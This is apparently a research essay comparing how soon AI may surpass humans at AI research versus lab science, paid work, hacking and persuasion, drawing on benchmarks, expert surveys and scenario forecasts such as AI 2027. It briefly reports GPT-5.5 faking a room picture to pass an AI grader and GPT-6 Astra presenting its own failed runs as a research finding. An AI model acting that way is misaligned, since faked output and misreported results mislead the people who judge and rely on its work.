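More computing power doesn't make cells grow faster. If a biologist spends a week designing an experiment that takes four weeks to run, each round takes five weeks. An AI that designed it in an hour would cut the round to just over four weeks, making the work about 1.25 times as fast. Better designs could save more time by making some rounds unnecessary, but each remaining experiment would still take four weeks to run.

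Slow experiments also make the skill harder to learn. An agent running four-week biology experiments one after another would get only 13 results in a year, compared with about 17,500 from 30-minute AI experiments. Even running 100 experiments at a time, it would need nearly eight years to get 10,000 results. Biologists can put hundreds of small tests on one plate, but the agent still has to wait four weeks before using the results to choose the next batch. Simulations are faster, but an agent trained on one can learn only the biology that the simulation includes.

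Some experiments in AI research are slow too, including full-scale training runs. But many smaller ones take minutes or hours, and a program can start them without any physical work. This is a strong reason to expect AI research to become superhuman before laboratory science as a whole. It is a weaker reason to expect AI research to become superhuman before experimental design, since models can already practise on some existing scientific data. AI could also be better at designing experiments than it appears, because a superhuman design may look ordinary until someone runs the experiment.

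### Why two tests of paid work disagree

For paid work, the two best-known tests give very different results. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* reports that GPT-5.5's work on GDPval was at least as good as a human professional's 84.9% of the time. On the Remote Labor Index, the same model matched the professional on only 6.3% of projects. The best result on the index is 15.8%, from Claude Fable 5. When the test came out less than a year earlier, the best agent scored 2.5% (Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*).

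*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) bases its tasks on the work of professionals in 44 occupations, who had an average of 14 years' experience. The Remote Labor Index uses 240 projects that freelancers had already completed for clients. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) compares both with a third test, APEX-Agents, which covers investment banking, consulting and corporate law.

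| | GDPval | APEX-Agents | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average human time | 7 hours | 2 hours | 29 hours |
| Material supplied | Only what the task needs | Many irrelevant files as well | Only what the task needs |
| Typical output | Documents and spreadsheets | Written answers | 3D models, video, audio, designs |
| Grading | Experts compare AI and human work | An AI checks a list of facts | Experts compare AI and human work |
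| Best score, February 2026 | 74% | 30% | 4% |

Length may not explain why agents fail at freelance projects. Longer projects should fail more often if they have more parts, since one bad part can ruin the whole project. An agent that got each of ten parts right 83% of the time would get all ten right only about 16% of the time. But the Center for AI Safety found that success on the Remote Labor Index didn't fall as human completion time rose. APEX-Agents also has shorter tasks than GDPval and lower scores, although its designers made the tasks hard for models on purpose.

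The kind of work probably matters more. Both GDPval and the Remote Labor Index supply the necessary context, but a typical GDPval task is to produce a document, which language models are good at. A freelance project in the Remote Labor Index may require an agent to operate design software and notice what is wrong with the result. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* reports that poor quality, such as childish-looking drawings and 3D models, was a problem in 45.6% of the early failures, and incomplete work in 35.7%.

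Neither score is therefore a good estimate of how much paid work AI can do. The index understates what AI can do because its designers chose projects that people could judge by eye or ear, which favoured multimedia work. But it also leaves out projects that need physical labour, direct contact with clients or long-term evaluation, some of which would be even harder for AI. GDPval gives each worker a clear request and nothing else to deal with, so it overstates AI's ability. Brand and Burnham conclude that even perfect scores on these tests wouldn't mean AI could do whole jobs.

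The models have probably improved a great deal, but the rise from 2.5% to 15.8% also has other causes. Early agents could spend at most $30 on each project, while Fable 5 could spend $150, partly because its tokens cost more. Newer agents also had better software and up to 24 hours to work.

Training on whole projects will be hard because people still have to grade them. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and adjusted it to match human grades of earlier models' work. The AI judge then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, almost three times the share that human judges passed. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a room, but its actual 3D model was malformed. A developer that trained agents with such a judge would risk rewarding fakes like this.

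### Does paid work lag behind AI research?

AI seems to be improving broadly at text-based work. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) collected over 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers on more than 6,000 text-based tasks. It found little evidence of sudden leaps in narrow sets of tasks, and much more evidence of continuous improvement across many. If this is right, AI's skill at AI research is unlikely to get far ahead of its skill at ordinary office work that consists of reading and writing.

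A model can improve at research-level mathematics without improving at ordinary paid work. GPT-6 Astra was much better than earlier models at research-level mathematics, but Artificial Analysis (2026) found that it scored about 45 points lower than GPT-5.6 Sol on a test adapted from GDPval. The test uses Elo scores, so a 45-point deficit means winning about 44% of comparisons. Astra took only about half as many steps per task, so it may have put in less effort.

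Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work, which includes planning research, analysing data and designing graphics. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026; a different Hong from the laboratory trial's) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met 65% of the requirements on average, and did better on clearly defined tasks than on open-ended ones. In one experiment, Astra set a limit too low, so 22% of runs returned no answer, and it then presented these failures as a finding about the models it was testing. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that both models also fell short of Epoch AI's standard for employees.

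Epoch AI had removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one attempt, so the remaining tasks are harder than the staff's work as a whole. But the results suggest that in both office work and AI research, AI fails at judgement before it fails at execution.

More output also doesn't necessarily bring a proportional increase in value. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no corresponding rise in downloads, as MIT Sloan reported in September 2026. At the upper figure, each release involved more than twice as much coding activity as before. Some of the extra code may prove useful later, but if people don't download more software, an AI that writes much more of it hasn't yet made programmers much more valuable to users.

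Ordinary paid work as a whole therefore lags behind the parts of AI research that are easiest to check, but perhaps not behind AI research as a whole. The ratings below are rough judgements, and "confidence" means confidence in the comparison with humans.

| Capability | Best current evidence | Nearest human comparison | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI research | Agents do the engineering well but produce poor open-ended research | Above specialists on some optimisation problems, below good researchers on open questions | Medium |
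| Forecasting | Likely parity on ForecastBench, and first place in a Metaculus Cup | About level with the best forecasters | Medium |
| Strategy as a whole | Only simulations, games and anecdotes | Unknown: it may look behind only because it is hard to measure | Very low |
| Designing laboratory experiments | Developers' benchmark results and a disputed discovery | Unknown: good designs are slow to confirm | Low |
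| Doing laboratory experiments | A trial with novices and simple robot demonstrations | Well below a trained technician | High |
| Self-contained office tasks | 84.9% wins or ties on GDPval | At least level with an experienced professional | Medium |
| Whole freelance projects | 15.8% on the Remote Labor Index | Below a professional on most projects | High for multimedia work, low for other work |

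## Why did surveyed experts place AI researcher among the last jobs to be automated?

Respondents to the largest surveys of AI researchers expected AI to be able to take over truck driving, retail sales and surgery before it could take over AI research. This seems to contradict the idea that superhuman skill at AI research will come first. Their opinion deserves consideration because they know the work well. But other answers in the same surveys imply a much earlier date for AI research, and some of the forecasts about coding and mathematics already look too late.

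### What the surveys asked

The surveys come from AI Impacts, a research group that has asked AI researchers nearly identical questions four times. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) describes the first survey, which went to 1,634 people in 2016 who had published at two leading machine learning conferences; 352 replied. *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) describes the second, which drew on the same two conferences and got 738 responses. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the third, from October 2023, which invited authors from six venues and got 2,778 responses, a rate of 15%.

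AI Impacts ran the fourth wave of its survey in December 2024 but published the results only in September 2026. It analysed answers from 1,580 researchers, and the response rate was 10%, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report.

AI Impacts (2022) asked respondents when four present-day occupations would become fully automatable: truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher. An occupation counts as fully automatable "when unaided machines can accomplish it better and more cheaply than human workers". The instructions add "Think feasibility, not adoption", so it doesn't matter whether any employer would replace its staff. Half of the respondents gave the number of years until a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of automation. The other half gave the chance of automation within 10, 20 and 50 years.

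*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* reports that the combined forecast from the 2016 survey gave even odds of automating truck driving by 2027, retail sales by 2031 and surgery by 2053, with AI research later than all three. In the 2022 survey, respondents gave a 90% chance of automating truck drivers within 50 years, 80% for retail salespersons and about 50% for surgeons, according to HolonIQ's *How likely are different occupations to be fully automated* (2023). Grace and colleagues chart the 2023 forecast dates for all four jobs, with a wide range around each.

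Portfolio gives a date for all occupations together in the fourth wave, but none for the individual jobs. In earlier waves, the question about all occupations came right after the questions about four individual jobs, so AI Impacts probably asked about those four again.

### Two answers that don't fit together

Respondents also forecast full automation. Some estimated when machines would be able to "accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", and others estimated when every occupation would be fully automatable. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance of full automation by the dates below.

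| Wave | Responses to the survey | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

These answers are very hard to reconcile. An occupation consists of tasks, so a machine that does every task better and more cheaply than people should be able to do every job, or nearly every job. AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, so the two groups should have held much the same opinions. The gap must therefore come mostly from the questions. It appears in all four waves, so it isn't a fluke of one small sample. In *AI Impacts Survey*, Zvi Mowshowitz called the 2023 survey "very large" and "full of contradictions".

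The question about AI researchers used the occupation wording, which produces the later dates. The task answers imply a much earlier date. The 2023 respondents thought it about as likely as not that machines could do every task by 2047, which would include every task in AI research. The same survey asked when AI could take a research question in machine learning, run a study and write a paper good enough for a leading conference. The combined answer was 19 years, or 2042. AI would almost certainly need to be able to do this before it could take over the whole job.

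So the task answers imply that AI research would be automated between about 2042 and 2047. These limits are rough, because different people answered each question. Respondents to the question about papers also judged only whether a well-funded laboratory could build such a system within a year, which is a looser test than whether it could do the work more cheaply than people. In the fourth wave, the upper limit fell to 2042.

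Truck driving, retail sales and surgery have the same upper limit. AI research could still be the last of the four to be automated, but if the experts' answers about tasks are right, it can't be automated many decades after the others.

### Why did AI research come so late?

The form of the question can change the forecast date greatly. The combined answer was 17 years when Grace and colleagues asked how long it would be until there was an even chance of machines doing every task, but 34 years when they named the years and asked for the chances. They didn't know which was more accurate, so they gave both equal weight. They also had to fit a smooth curve to each person's three answers and then average the curves. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both steps require judgement.

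How capable machines must be also depends on the definition. In a 2019 survey reported in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues asked researchers when machines would do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. That is a much lower bar than doing every task better and more cheaply than any worker.

But the survey used the same wording for all four jobs, so the wording doesn't easily explain why AI research came after surgery. Grace and colleagues suggest that some respondents may have considered when employers would adopt AI, despite the instructions, or pictured physical work when they read "occupation". Either mistake should have led respondents to place surgery later than AI research, because surgeons work with their hands on patients who might refuse a machine, while AI researchers work at computers for companies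 that are eager to automate their jobs.

The experts may have placed AI researcher late because the survey question covered the whole job. A job becomes fully automatable only when AI can do its hardest essential part, so the whole job should become automatable later than most of its parts.

The 2023 answers fit this explanation fairly well. Respondents gave AI at least even odds of being able to download and fine-tune a language model by itself by 2028, at least 14 years before the date they gave for a good machine learning paper. Fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further to improve it at something, is ordinary research engineering. But the answers about tasks still don't put AI research as a whole among the first things to be automated. Only two of the survey's 39 tasks had later dates than the machine learning paper, and both were in research mathematics.

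Respondents may also have known about difficulties in their own job that outsiders would miss. Grace and colleagues asked them to name an existing occupation that would be among the last to become fully automatable. The most answers, 91, fell under computer and mathematical occupations, which include AI research. Another 77 named jobs in the natural and social sciences, 56 named healthcare practitioners and technicians, and 49 named managers. Computing's lead over the sciences is small enough to be due to chance. Respondents had also just answered a question about AI researchers, which may have made them think of that job.

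Knowing a job well can mislead people too, if it makes other jobs look simpler than they are. Someone who spends all day choosing between experiments sees how much judgement that takes, but may never have watched a surgeon deal with unexpected bleeding. AI Impacts could help separate knowledge from this bias by asking surgeons and truck drivers the same four questions. If each group said its own job would be automated last, familiarity would be the likely cause.

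Finally, respondents may have ranked jobs by how hard people find them. Few people can do either of the two tasks with the latest predicted dates, which were proving new theorems good enough for a top mathematics journal (22 years) and solving a famous unsolved problem (27 years). But AI can improve quickly at tasks few people can do if a program can check the answers, as it did on FrontierMath, and it can improve slowly at tasks most adults can learn, such as driving.

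Respondents considered more than how hard a task is for humans. They gave 17 years for installing the wiring in a new house, nearly as long as for the research paper, so they evidently knew that robots struggle with physical work. They seem to have thought much less about whether a task supplies its own training signal. That is understandable, because the first three waves came before reinforcement learning on checkable answers became a major part of training language models, and the fourth came just as this was starting.

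### What people closer to the work expected

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) got different answers when they interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Eleven of the researchers worked or had worked at leading AI companies. Seventeen of the 25 described roughly the same sequence, in which AI becomes very good at programming, takes over larger pieces of research and eventually does AI research by itself. One company researcher said that a model which is really good at coding is "almost already very good at ML R&D".

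Company researchers mostly saw a fairly clear path to automating the job of AI researcher, while academics more often saw major obstacles. Company researchers also know the job well, so that knowledge alone is not enough to make someone place it last.

The two studies disagree less than they first appear to, because both groups expected AI to master carrying out research before judgement, though they differed over how soon judgement would follow. Fifteen of the interviewees distinguished between having research ideas and carrying them out, and they often expected ideas to be harder for AI. Two thought the difficulty was telling good ideas from bad ones, since AI can already produce plenty of ideas. One PhD student argued that most research ideas are mediocre and a few are extremely valuable, whereas models tend to learn what is typical. The survey respondents similarly expected AI to be able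 to fine-tune a model long before it could write a good paper.

The interviews can't settle that, partly because of how Field and colleagues recruited participants. They invited 182 researchers, and 25 agreed. Seven of the 25 came from a search for publications on topics such as recursive self-improvement, eight from conference workshops on related subjects, and ten from recommendations and personal contacts. The team tried to include critics, but people who take automated AI research seriously were probably still more likely to take part. The interviews also focused on AI research, its risks and how to govern it, so they provide little evidence about whether AI will master research before persuasion or strategy.

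The two groups also have different incentives. Company researchers can see unreleased systems, and one described watching past objections turn out to be false. But their employers need investors, and academics who believe strongly in rapid progress are more likely to leave for these companies. In universities, the pressure is towards scepticism. One PhD student told Field and colleagues that academics who raise the idea of an intelligence explosion risk being ridiculed as crackpots, and a professor described scepticism as part of the culture.

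AI Impacts recruits survey respondents through academic publications, so its results probably lean towards the academic view. Portfolio reports that the fourth wave probably has too few researchers from the leading companies, because those companies publish less than they used to.

Many survey respondents also doubted that automating research would greatly accelerate technological progress. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) asked about the argument that if AI did nearly all research and development, technological progress would become more than ten times as fast within five years. Only 29% thought this argument was likely to be broadly correct, 24% gave it about even odds, and 47% thought it unlikely. Someone who rejects the argument has little reason to expect the remaining jobs to be automated soon after AI research.

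A third group is harder to accuse of a shared interest. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes a panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and people with strong forecasting records. In April and May 2026, the panel's median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence existed. Assuming it arrives by then, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

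The panel's definition requires AI to be better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. AI research is one of these, so 2050 is another upper limit and does not show whether AI research comes early or late within the group. The panel also answered questions specifically about AI research. The institute wrote in its report on those answers, *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026), that recent benchmark results suggested its median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

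| Study | Who answered | When | Main expectation | What might bias them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues | 2,778 authors of published AI research | October 2023 | AI research is among the last work that AI will master | Few had access to unreleased systems, and many would be judging their own job |
| Field and colleagues | 25 researchers from companies, universities and elsewhere | August–September 2025 | Strong coding leads to automated AI research | Many already took an interest in the subject, and some had a stake in an AI company |
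| Forecasting Research Institute | Scientists, industry leaders, economists and forecasters | April–May 2026 | AI surpasses strong professionals at all mainly non-physical work around 2050 | Many had no direct experience of frontier AI research |

More recent statements tend to put automated research earlier. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, a September 2026 policy paper, argues that AI is on track to automate most, and possibly all, AI research and development within a few years. In October 2026, Cybernews polled 103 people who had written or contributed to AI papers. About 26% thought AI could already speed up its own development by helping to build better versions of itself, and another 21% expected this within two years, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*.

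That poll is small, and it doesn't show that the people who answered the AI Impacts survey suddenly changed their minds. AI could help improve itself long before it can replace every AI researcher.

### How have the survey forecasts turned out?

Most of the surveys' long-range forecasts are for dates still far away, but some of the shorter ones can already be checked. Respondents gave AI even odds of completing the fine-tuning task by 2028. By August 2026, Claude agents in the experiment by Chen and colleagues were doing more than that, devising ways to train small models and improving the models' scores on chosen benchmarks. Respondents also gave AI at least even odds of building a payment-processing website from scratch by 2028. Claude wrote a C compiler almost entirely by itself in early 2026, so a payment site is presumably within reach.

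The forecast for a good machine learning paper looks better. In 2026, Kirgis and colleagues had AI agents attempt roughly this task, and human graders rejected the results. This only weakly supports the forecast date of 2042, which is still about 16 years away. The 22-year and 27-year forecasts for mathematics look much too late given AI results on FrontierMath, although solving a set problem isn't the same as choosing and proving a new theorem.

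If the 50% forecasts were well calibrated, AI would achieve about half of the tasks before their forecast dates and half after, so one early success doesn't by itself make a forecast wrong. A fair test would score all 39 tasks, including the physical ones, but these few examples all involve work at a computer.

The respondents' revisions suggest that long-range dates are much less stable than forecasts about particular tasks, and the date for automating AI researchers is a long-range one. In 2016, the forecast date for machines doing every task was 45 years away. By late 2024, it was 18 years away. Most of that change came in the 14 months between the second and third waves, when ChatGPT came out and the date moved 13 years earlier. Forecasts for individual tasks changed much less over the same period. Of the 32 tasks that appeared in both waves, 21 moved earlier and 11 moved later, with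 an average change of one year.

Grace and colleagues note that their respondents are experts in AI with no known skill at forecasting, and that large framing effects are a sign of inaccuracy. Averaging many noisy guesses can still be useful, but it doesn't remove an error that most respondents share, such as overlooking how easily a program can check mathematics and code.

The late date respondents gave for automating the job of AI researcher deserves very little weight, because it conflicts with their own answers about tasks, and even the latest survey wave came before most of the progress in coding agents. Their ranking of the job among the last to be automated deserves a little more weight, because people who do the work expected its hardest parts to take a long time to automate, and tests from 2026 suggest they were right about which parts those are.

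Even a reliable ranking of these four jobs would provide little evidence about the strong research-first claim, which compares AI research with hacking, persuasion and strategy. One task in the 2023 survey comes close to allowing such a comparison. Respondents expected AI to be able to find and patch a security flaw in widely used open-source software within ten years, compared with 19 years for writing a good machine learning paper. Patching one flaw is far from superhuman hacking, but the difference, like the evidence from Mythos Preview and Astra, suggests that hacking skill will come before AI research skill.

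## What order do the scenario forecasts of 2024 to 2026 assume?

Most researchers in these surveys gave dates without explaining how AI would get from one skill to the next. Scenario writers do explain it, and in most scenarios since 2024, AI first takes over AI research and then uses that skill to become superhuman at nearly everything else. Only some writers argue for this order. In the most detailed forecasts, it follows mainly from how the milestones are defined, and even those forecasts allow for hacking or persuasion to come earlier.

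### Automating one job instead of all of them

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who used to work at OpenAI, argues for the order most directly. In *Situational Awareness* (June 2024), he called it plausible that AI could do the work of an AI researcher by 2027. He argued that AI companies only need to automate this one job, so it hardly matters if AI still struggles with robots, laboratories and many other things. AI researchers read papers, think of experiments, write code and interpret results, all at a computer. He thought millions of automated researchers could fit a decade of progress in algorithms into a year or less, and the systems they built could solve robotics and the other sciences.

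This is a good argument for AI research coming before laboratory science or manual work. It is a much weaker argument for AI research coming before hacking, persuasion by text or strategy, since people can do those at a computer too. Aschenbrenner also expected the automated researcher to be a general remote worker that could do many other office jobs. He therefore gave AI research a lead of about a year over systems vastly better than people at everything, but little or no lead over ordinary office work.

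In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (March 2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argued that AI could drive a century of technological progress in a few years. They reasoned that the total amount of research AI can do is growing far faster than the amount people can do, and should far exceed it soon after the two become equal. AI that improves AI would make this happen sooner, but they thought existing trends might be enough without it. Their conclusion could therefore be right even if AI became good at every kind of research at about the same time.

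*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, a September 2026 policy paper by more than 20 authors, is closer to Aschenbrenner's view. It treats automated AI research as the possible cause of rapid gains in other abilities. As with Bostrom's bootstrapping claim, this doesn't mean AI research has to come first.

### AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes the same process month by month. A fictional company, OpenBrain, builds coding agents and uses them to speed up its own research. It has a superhuman coder in March 2027, a superhuman AI researcher in August and superintelligence around the end of the year.

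The authors set a very high bar for the coder. As AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) explains, a superhuman coder is as productive as a company whose programmers are all as good as its best one, work 30 times as fast and have 30 copies each. (The AI Futures Project is the small forecasting group that Kokotajlo leads and that published the scenario.)

A supplement to the scenario gives reasons for each later step. The authors first estimated how long each step would take if people did all the research, then adjusted for the speedup from AI.

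- From superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher: about four years of human research. The coder still lacks research taste, although the authors gave a 15% chance that the training which made it a superhuman coder would have supplied taste as well.
- From there to a "superintelligent AI researcher", whose lead over the company's best researcher is twice the best researcher's lead over the median one: about 19 years. The authors based this partly on the first gap and on how quickly research runs into diminishing returns.
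- From there to superintelligence: about 95 years, because the system has to extend its advantage from AI research to virtually every other kind of thinking.

In the supplement, AI speeds up research by a factor of 5 at the first milestone, 25 at the second, 250 at the third and 2,000 at the last. The geometric mean of the speedups at the start and end of each step gives a rough average. By this estimate, the first step takes 4 / √(5 × 25) years, or about four months, the second about three months, and the third less than two.

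So AI research leads general superintelligence by 114 years of human work, but by only four or five months on the calendar. The calendar lead is short almost entirely because of the speedups, which were guesses about systems that nobody had built.

Hacking matters early in the scenario, as a by-product of training OpenBrain's agents to code. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, AI's potential in cyberwarfare may get the US government's attention in early 2027, months before the superhuman AI researcher arrives. The scenario assumes that AI research is the skill that makes progress in all the others so fast, but it doesn't assume that AI research is the first skill to give someone power.

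The *AI 2027* team didn't present 2027 as its median date. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland said that the team had picked a timeline close to its most likely year. He added that specific hypotheses are worth spelling out even when a particular one is unlikely. Scott Alexander, one of the scenario's authors, suggested on Astral Codex Ten that readers treat it as roughly an 80th-percentile fast outcome. The full scenario is also much less likely to be right than any one of its many steps, so the order of events deserves more attention than the month assigned to each.

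### How the AI Futures Model works

In December 2025, the group replaced the calculations behind *AI 2027* with a single model. It simulates an AI company whose progress depends on its computing power, staff and existing AI systems. The model's three main milestones have precise definitions.

| Milestone | What it means | Test in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder (AC) | AI can replace a company's whole coding staff | Using 5% of the company's computing power, it is as productive as all the human coders working without AI |
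| Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | AI makes all the company's human researchers obsolete | Using 1% of the computing power, its research taste is as good as if every human researcher were as skilled as the best one; it must also be an AC |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | AI is at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | With a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare, it could automate 95% of US remote jobs |

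In August 2026, the group described a company with the AC as one that would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

The first stage ends when coding is automated. The December model starts from METR's trend in time horizons and a guess about how long a time horizon an automated coder (AC) needs. It then adjusts the trend because growth in computing power and staff may slow down, AI may speed up its own development, and each doubling of the time horizon may be easier than the last. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (February 2026) pointed out that the parameter controlling whether doublings get easier could alone move the AC from 2028 to 2049.

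In the second stage, AI acquires research taste. The length of this stage depends on how good the AI's taste already is when coding becomes automated, how quickly that taste improves, and how much automated coding speeds up research. Computing power limits this speedup, since the company still has to run its experiments.

The third stage begins once people are no longer needed for AI research. AI improves itself until it reaches TED-AI and eventually superintelligence, or until progress slows and the company has to wait for more chips. AI Futures Project warns that the model mainly tracks AI research skill and that its conversion to general ability is "very rough".

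The order of the milestones comes largely from their definitions. An SAR has to be an AC, so the SAR can't arrive before the AC. A system that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks would almost certainly match them at AI research too, so TED-AI can't easily arrive before the SAR. The model doesn't track persuasion or hacking separately, so it could give the same three dates even if AI became superhuman at persuasion in 2026 and at hacking in 2027.

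### How the dates moved

With Lifland's median settings, the new model predicted a superhuman coder in December 2031, almost five years later than the old model's prediction of January 2027. About two of those years came from assuming that AI would speed up research less before coding was fully automated. Slower growth in computing power and staff, the cost of running experiments, and revised estimates of the time-horizon trend each added about a year.

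The forecasters then adjusted the model's output by judgement. The table gives their own medians.

| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | 2028 | 2030 |
| December 2025 | AC | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | AC | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | AC | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | SAR | 2027 | 2027 |

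In April 2026, the forecasters moved their dates about a year and a half earlier. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains that time horizons had grown faster than the forecasters expected. Kokotajlo had also been impressed by Claude Opus 4.6, and he cut the time horizon he thought an AC needed from three years to one.

By August, the group no longer thought time horizons were the best guide. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, preferred to extrapolate coding uplift, meaning how much AI speeds up a company's programmers. Their simplest version assumes that uplift minus one doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2 at the time, that an AC would need an uplift of 20, and that the doubling time was five months. The quantity then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes

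log₂ 19 ≈ 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months.

That gives May 2028. A doubling time of 3.5 months, which the group calculated from Anthropic's staff surveys, would give November 2027. Kokotajlo got similar dates in the full model using two other methods, one based on time horizons and the other on AI companies' revenue.

The authors were still very uncertain. Lifland gave a 10% chance of an AC by June 2027 and a 10% chance that it would not arrive until after October 2070. Brendan Halstead, the third author, had a median of January 2029. All three dates assume that companies go as fast as technically feasible.

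The November revision was much larger. After METR's study of Anthropic, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calculated that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had given this less than a 4% chance by November. All six authors now expected an SAR in 2027, if nobody deliberately slowed down, and put the chance of TED-AI before 2028 at between 35% and 65%. Lifland's median for the SAR had previously been about 2030.

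It's reasonable to change a forecast a lot after a result that surprising, but one of the new dates needs particular care. To get it, the authors kept only the simulations that had reached a 1.7-fold speedup by November 2026, and half of those had an SAR by February 2027. If fewer than 4% of simulations match what happened, the world may be following one of those rare paths, or the model may be wrong about how AI progress works. If the model is wrong, the remaining simulations could also be wrong about what happens next. The authors discuss several ways the model might be wrong and say they couldn't reach strong conclusions.

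In the median surviving simulation, AI's research taste already matched a median researcher's in September 2026. Preliminary results from P-Zero Research, which Halstead cited in August, give this some support, with Claude Opus 5 matching expert humans on tests of research taste that a program can check. But Claude Opus 4.8, an older model, did badly at open-ended research in Kirgis and colleagues' study. Neither study is conclusive, but the forecast depends on the kind of taste that P-Zero measured carrying over to open-ended research.

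Zvi Mowshowitz also thought the group had moved too far. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, he put the chance of an SAR in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, but said he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He asked why forecasters had needed METR to confirm what Anthropic and OpenAI were already saying about their own pace.

### How long a lead do the dates imply?

The lead for AI research in the model is the time between the SAR and TED-AI. In December 2025, Lifland gave a 30% chance that AI would go from an AC to superintelligence in less than a year, and a 60% chance that it would take less than three. The SAR and TED-AI both fall within that period, so his forecast implies at least a 30% chance that the lead is less than a year and at least a 60% chance that it is less than three.

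The model's headline dates follow a similar pattern. *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？* (一色, 2026) reports them as May 2031 for the AC and July 2034 for superintelligence, 38 months apart. In April 2026, the group moved its dates for TED-AI forward by about as much as its dates for the AC, so the AC's expected lead over TED-AI probably changed little.

The November forecast implies a shorter lead. Nobody had an SAR when the forecast came out on 10 November 2026, so if TED-AI arrives before 2028, the lead can be at most about 14 months. The least confident author gave TED-AI a 35% chance of arriving before 2028, and the most confident gave it 65%. To be consistent, each author must give a lead that short an even higher chance, because the lead could also be short if both milestones arrived later.

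Kokotajlo's forecasts also put coding ahead of the rest of AI research. In August, his median for the AC was November 2027, and he gave even odds of an SAR before 2029, just over a year later. That gap is a fair guide to his median for the time between the two, though the two figures can differ.

These leads are over the last skill to reach the level of top experts, because TED-AI requires virtually all skills to reach it. The strong research-first claim requires a lead over the earliest of the other skills. If a forecaster expected hacking to be superhuman in 2026, AI research in 2027 and everything else in 2028, the lead would be a year by the model's measure, but the strong claim would be false because hacking came first.

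### Forecasts that don't put AI research first

METR's simpler model assumes no order among the parts of AI research. It doesn't separate research taste from software engineering, and predicts only that AI will have automated 99% of the work by about 2032. The model is meant to predict how long it will take to automate AI research, not how quickly AI would improve afterwards.

In GATE, an economic model that Epoch AI published in 2025, AI spreads across the whole economy. As companies invest in chips and better algorithms, AI can do a growing share of the tasks people are paid for. The extra output pays for more investment, which automates more tasks. AI research speeds this up, but the model has no stage where AI masters research first and the rest of the economy follows. AI Futures Project says GATE's median settings give AGI in 2034.

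The order in GATE is an assumption, as it is in the AI Futures Model. GATE ranks tasks by how much computing power they need, which leaves out much of what could put AI research ahead, such as a developer's choice to train for it or the ease of checking code. But the model shows that one can predict very capable AI in the 2030s without giving AI research a special lead. It also fits Erdil and Barnett's argument that companies will earn more from broad automation.

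In *AI as Normal Technology* (April 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor disagreed with the other forecasters about the pace of change as well as its order. They compared AI with electricity and the internet, and expected its effects to take decades. New methods have to become useful products, and then organisations have to learn to use them, often under safety rules that slow them down. They expected different kinds of work to change at different times, depending on how much harm mistakes can do and how quickly people can adapt.

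Much of that argument is about adoption rather than ability, and it is weakest for AI research, because an AI company can start using a new model on the day it finishes training. But Narayanan and Kapoor also doubted that AI's abilities would meaningfully exceed those of trained people at forecasting world events or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

The first prediction has held up so far, since AI forecasters are about level with the best people, but it may fail within another year or two. There is no good test of the second. Getting people to give away part of an unexpected £1 barely counts as getting them to act against their interests. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right about both, AI could become superhuman at research first simply because it never becomes superhuman at those other skills.

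### How much does the agreement count?

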